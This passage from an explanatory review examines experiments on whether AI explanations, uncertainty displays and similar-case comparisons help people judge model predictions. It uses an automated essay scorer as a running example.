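To interpret these effects, Guo and colleagues ask how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. They prove that an explanation computed only from the text and the prediction adds nothing for someone who already has both and can use them perfectly, because she could work out the explanation herself. Real people can't use them perfectly, so an explanation may still help them notice or use information in the text. The ideal decision-maker also knows how every feature of a text relates to the right answer, which a teacher grading essays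 probably doesn't.

In the theory, the most an explanation could help is the estimated gain an ideal decision-maker would get from the texts, minus the gain people already achieve without explanations. For the hotel reviews, people achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. For the sentiment tasks, almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that this analysis would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

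Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain why they helped. They may have made people follow the classifier more often. By the formula above, people who can't tell an 87% accurate classifier's correct verdicts from its wrong ones would gain 7 points by following it about 9.5 percentage points more often.

The real highlights added only 3 points more than the random ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Without the random condition, all 10 points would have looked like a benefit of explaining the classifier. A study of decisions about essay grades therefore needs a group that sees shuffled word scores, just as a study of trust does.

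### Highlights for right and wrong answers

People may follow a mistaken model partly because its explanation looks convincing. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They showed 136 participants a question about a short passage, the passage itself and an answer supposedly from an AI, and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and others saw words that people had highlighted to justify the answer.

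| Highlighted words | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Chosen by people | 71.9% |
| The answer only | 71.7% |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant (p = 0.28), and each condition had only about 15 people. The wrong answers could also differ between conditions, because some came from the language model and others from people. Participants clearly found the human highlights more helpful than integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale. As in the study of ChatGPT detectors, people did not perform best with the explanation they preferred.

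Across all conditions, including some with written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the AI's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Those who reported more trust in the AI tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38). Pafla and colleagues see a risk that trust and helpful-looking explanations lead people to accept wrong answers without checking them properly. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after judging all the answers. Someone who noticed several mistakes would score better and have reason to trust the AI less, so the correlation could appear even if trust didn't affect anyone's decisions.

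Whether greater suspicion helps also depends on the share of wrong answers. In this experiment it could do little harm, because people accepted nearly all the right answers. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion might do more harm than good.

For one type of written explanation, the researchers instructed ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct. Half the answers were wrong, so half of these explanations were bound to be misleading. Participants who read this type of explanation judged 67.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for the same questions without explanations. That difference could be due to chance, but explanations that always support the answer give readers little help in spotting a wrong one.

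### Averages over many studies

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, which helps when individual studies are small. Pafla and colleagues describe one by Schemmer and colleagues, who started with hundreds of papers but found only nine suitable studies. Adding explanations to AI assistance did not significantly improve classification, and the average effect was about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect.

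Guo and colleagues cite a more recent and much larger meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions. About half involved explanations, which didn't significantly improve the quality of decisions either.

These averages are good evidence that adding an explanation does not generally improve decisions. They are weaker evidence about a particular use, because the studies pair different kinds of explanation with models that range from no better than their users to far better. As the single experiments above show, an explanation that makes people less critical can help them when the classifier is 87% accurate, but harm the same people when they know more than the model.

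### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is most likely to prevent a mistake if a user can check it faster than solve the problem alone. One question in the study by Pafla and colleagues was about the highest annual fees that British private schools charge pupils who don't board. The passage gave fees of £21,000 and above for day pupils and over £27,000 for boarders. If an AI answered £27,000, highlighting the words about boarders would let a reader see the mistake in seconds.

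Highlighting possible errors in a translation can help a translator who knows both languages, because she can check whether each highlighted word is wrong. A reader who doesn't know the source language can't check, so for her the highlight is only more advice. Highlights could also harm the translator's work if she pays less attention to the rest of the sentence, because the automatic systems that mark errors miss many of them. A test of such highlights should therefore record how many highlighted errors translators correct, which errors they overlook elsewhere, and how long they take.

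An essay grade is harder to check. A score of +0.3 for "therefore" shows how the word affected the model's grade, but a teacher still has to judge the argument to know whether the grade is right. Word scores can reveal a bad reason, such as a large contribution from the name of a school in the header, but a grade can be wrong even when the reasons look sound.

Guo and colleagues dispute that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A warning that the model is unreliable may persuade users to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't show whether any particular prediction is right. The apartment experiments support this, because the warning about bedrooms and bathrooms directed people's attention to something their own knowledge already covered better than the model did, though it didn't give them the correct price.

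Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, provide some evidence that explanations citing specific facts can improve decisions. They organized trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents based on language models. In one part of the game, each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

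These were written explanations of facts, not attributions, and they weren't randomly assigned, so agents that cited clues may also have given better answers. The same study found that people trusted explanations containing quotations, although quotations weren't among the features that best predicted whether an agent was right. Citing the question may therefore also persuade people of wrong answers.

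### Thinking first

Asking users to form their own opinion first seems a simple way to stop them from accepting a score automatically, and it lets researchers measure the weight of advice. In the third apartment experiment, where people gave their own estimates first, showing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. But this compares separate experiments, and the third also had a shorter training phase. In the age experiment, people who guessed before seeing the prediction had an average error of 8.5 years, almost the same as the 8.4 years for those who saw it immediately.

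An initial guess can also make people stubborn. Teams in the trivia tournaments missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7% of cases. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%. Asking people to guess first may therefore make them rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

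Even so, collaboration helped the players. In 5.5% of cases, a team's final answer was right although neither the team nor the agents had it right at first. A written explanation can start a discussion that leads to a new answer. It is unclear whether highlighted words can do the same for a teacher considering an essay grade, since they contain no argument for her to question.

### Showing uncertainty

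Attribution scores show what a prediction depends on, but a user deciding whether to follow it may care more about how wrong it could be. In the age experiment, one group saw a range, such as 27 to 29, that widened when the network was less certain. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people shown the network's own heatmap. The range was the only one of the best-performing displays that did no significant harm when people were accurate and the network wasn't. But the differences between those displays weren't significant.

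*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a model's reliability. Its 272 participants used a table of personal data to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. Those with AI help saw the predictions of a model that was 80% accurate. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or how often it was right for similar people.

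Any information about the model's performance improved people's decisions. Confidence scores and the model's accuracy for similar people also helped participants tell when to follow a prediction, and accuracy for similar people seemed slightly more helpful. Neither could reveal all the errors, because the researchers chose cases in which half of the model's mistakes came with a misleadingly high figure. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which a teacher using an essay scorer usually wouldn't.

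Confidence scores are useful only if they are reliable. In the trivia tournaments, when a team and an AI agent disagreed, the agent's confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting which of them was right. Developers of an essay scorer can check reliability by giving each predicted grade a range and measuring how often a careful human grade falls inside it. If 90% ranges contain only 60% of the human grades, showing them would make users overconfident.

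### Similar past cases

A prediction is also easier to judge if the user can compare it with similar cases whose true values are known. RETRO-VIZ, which de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) present in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, does this for regression models with numerical inputs. It first discards the 10% of training cases on which the model made the largest errors. It then finds the remaining cases most similar to the new one and calculates

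R = −(β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂)

Here d₁ is the average distance to the similar cases, and d₂ is the difference between the prediction and those cases' average true value. The weight β is normally 0.5. A score further below zero means a less trustworthy prediction.

Suppose an essay scorer predicts a grade of 4.5, and people gave the three most similar essays grades of 3, 3 and 3.6. Those grades average 3.2, so d₂ is 1.3. If d₁ is 0.5, then R = −(0.25 + 0.65) = −0.9. The two distances have different units, because d₂ is in grade points and d₁ depends on how the software represents an essay as numbers. Developers would have to put them on comparable scales for the equal weights to mean much.

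De Bie and colleagues tested the score with 13 datasets and nine models. Predictions with lower scores had larger errors in all 117 combinations of dataset and model, with an average correlation of −0.56. The correlation was weaker for models based on decision trees, which can only predict values within the range of their training data. In many of the tests, the researchers moved important features outside their usual range, which makes a new case unusually easy to recognize as different.

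The method also draws a chart comparing the new case with its neighbors, feature by feature. The researchers showed such charts for sales forecasts to 41 data scientists and analysts at a large retailer. Between 93% and 98% correctly chose the more trustworthy of two predictions, and 68% to 83% gave the right reason for a prediction's trustworthiness. However, a choice counted as correct if it agreed with the R score, not with the forecast's actual error, so the study shows that analysts could read the charts but doesn't show that the charts helped them make better forecasts. Only 34% agreed that the chart gave them all the information they needed.

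For text, a system could find the nearest cases by comparing the encoder's pooled vectors, then show the user those essays with their human grades. Unlike attribution scores, these would give the user evidence about the right grade that doesn't come from the model's own prediction. But reading similar texts takes more effort than comparing a row of sales figures, which takes seconds, and Bansal and colleagues avoided showing training examples for text because of the extra mental effort. A teacher who has to read three other essays to check one grade may find it quicker to grade the essay herself. In the hotel-review task, showing two similar reviews improved accuracy by about as much as random highlights did.
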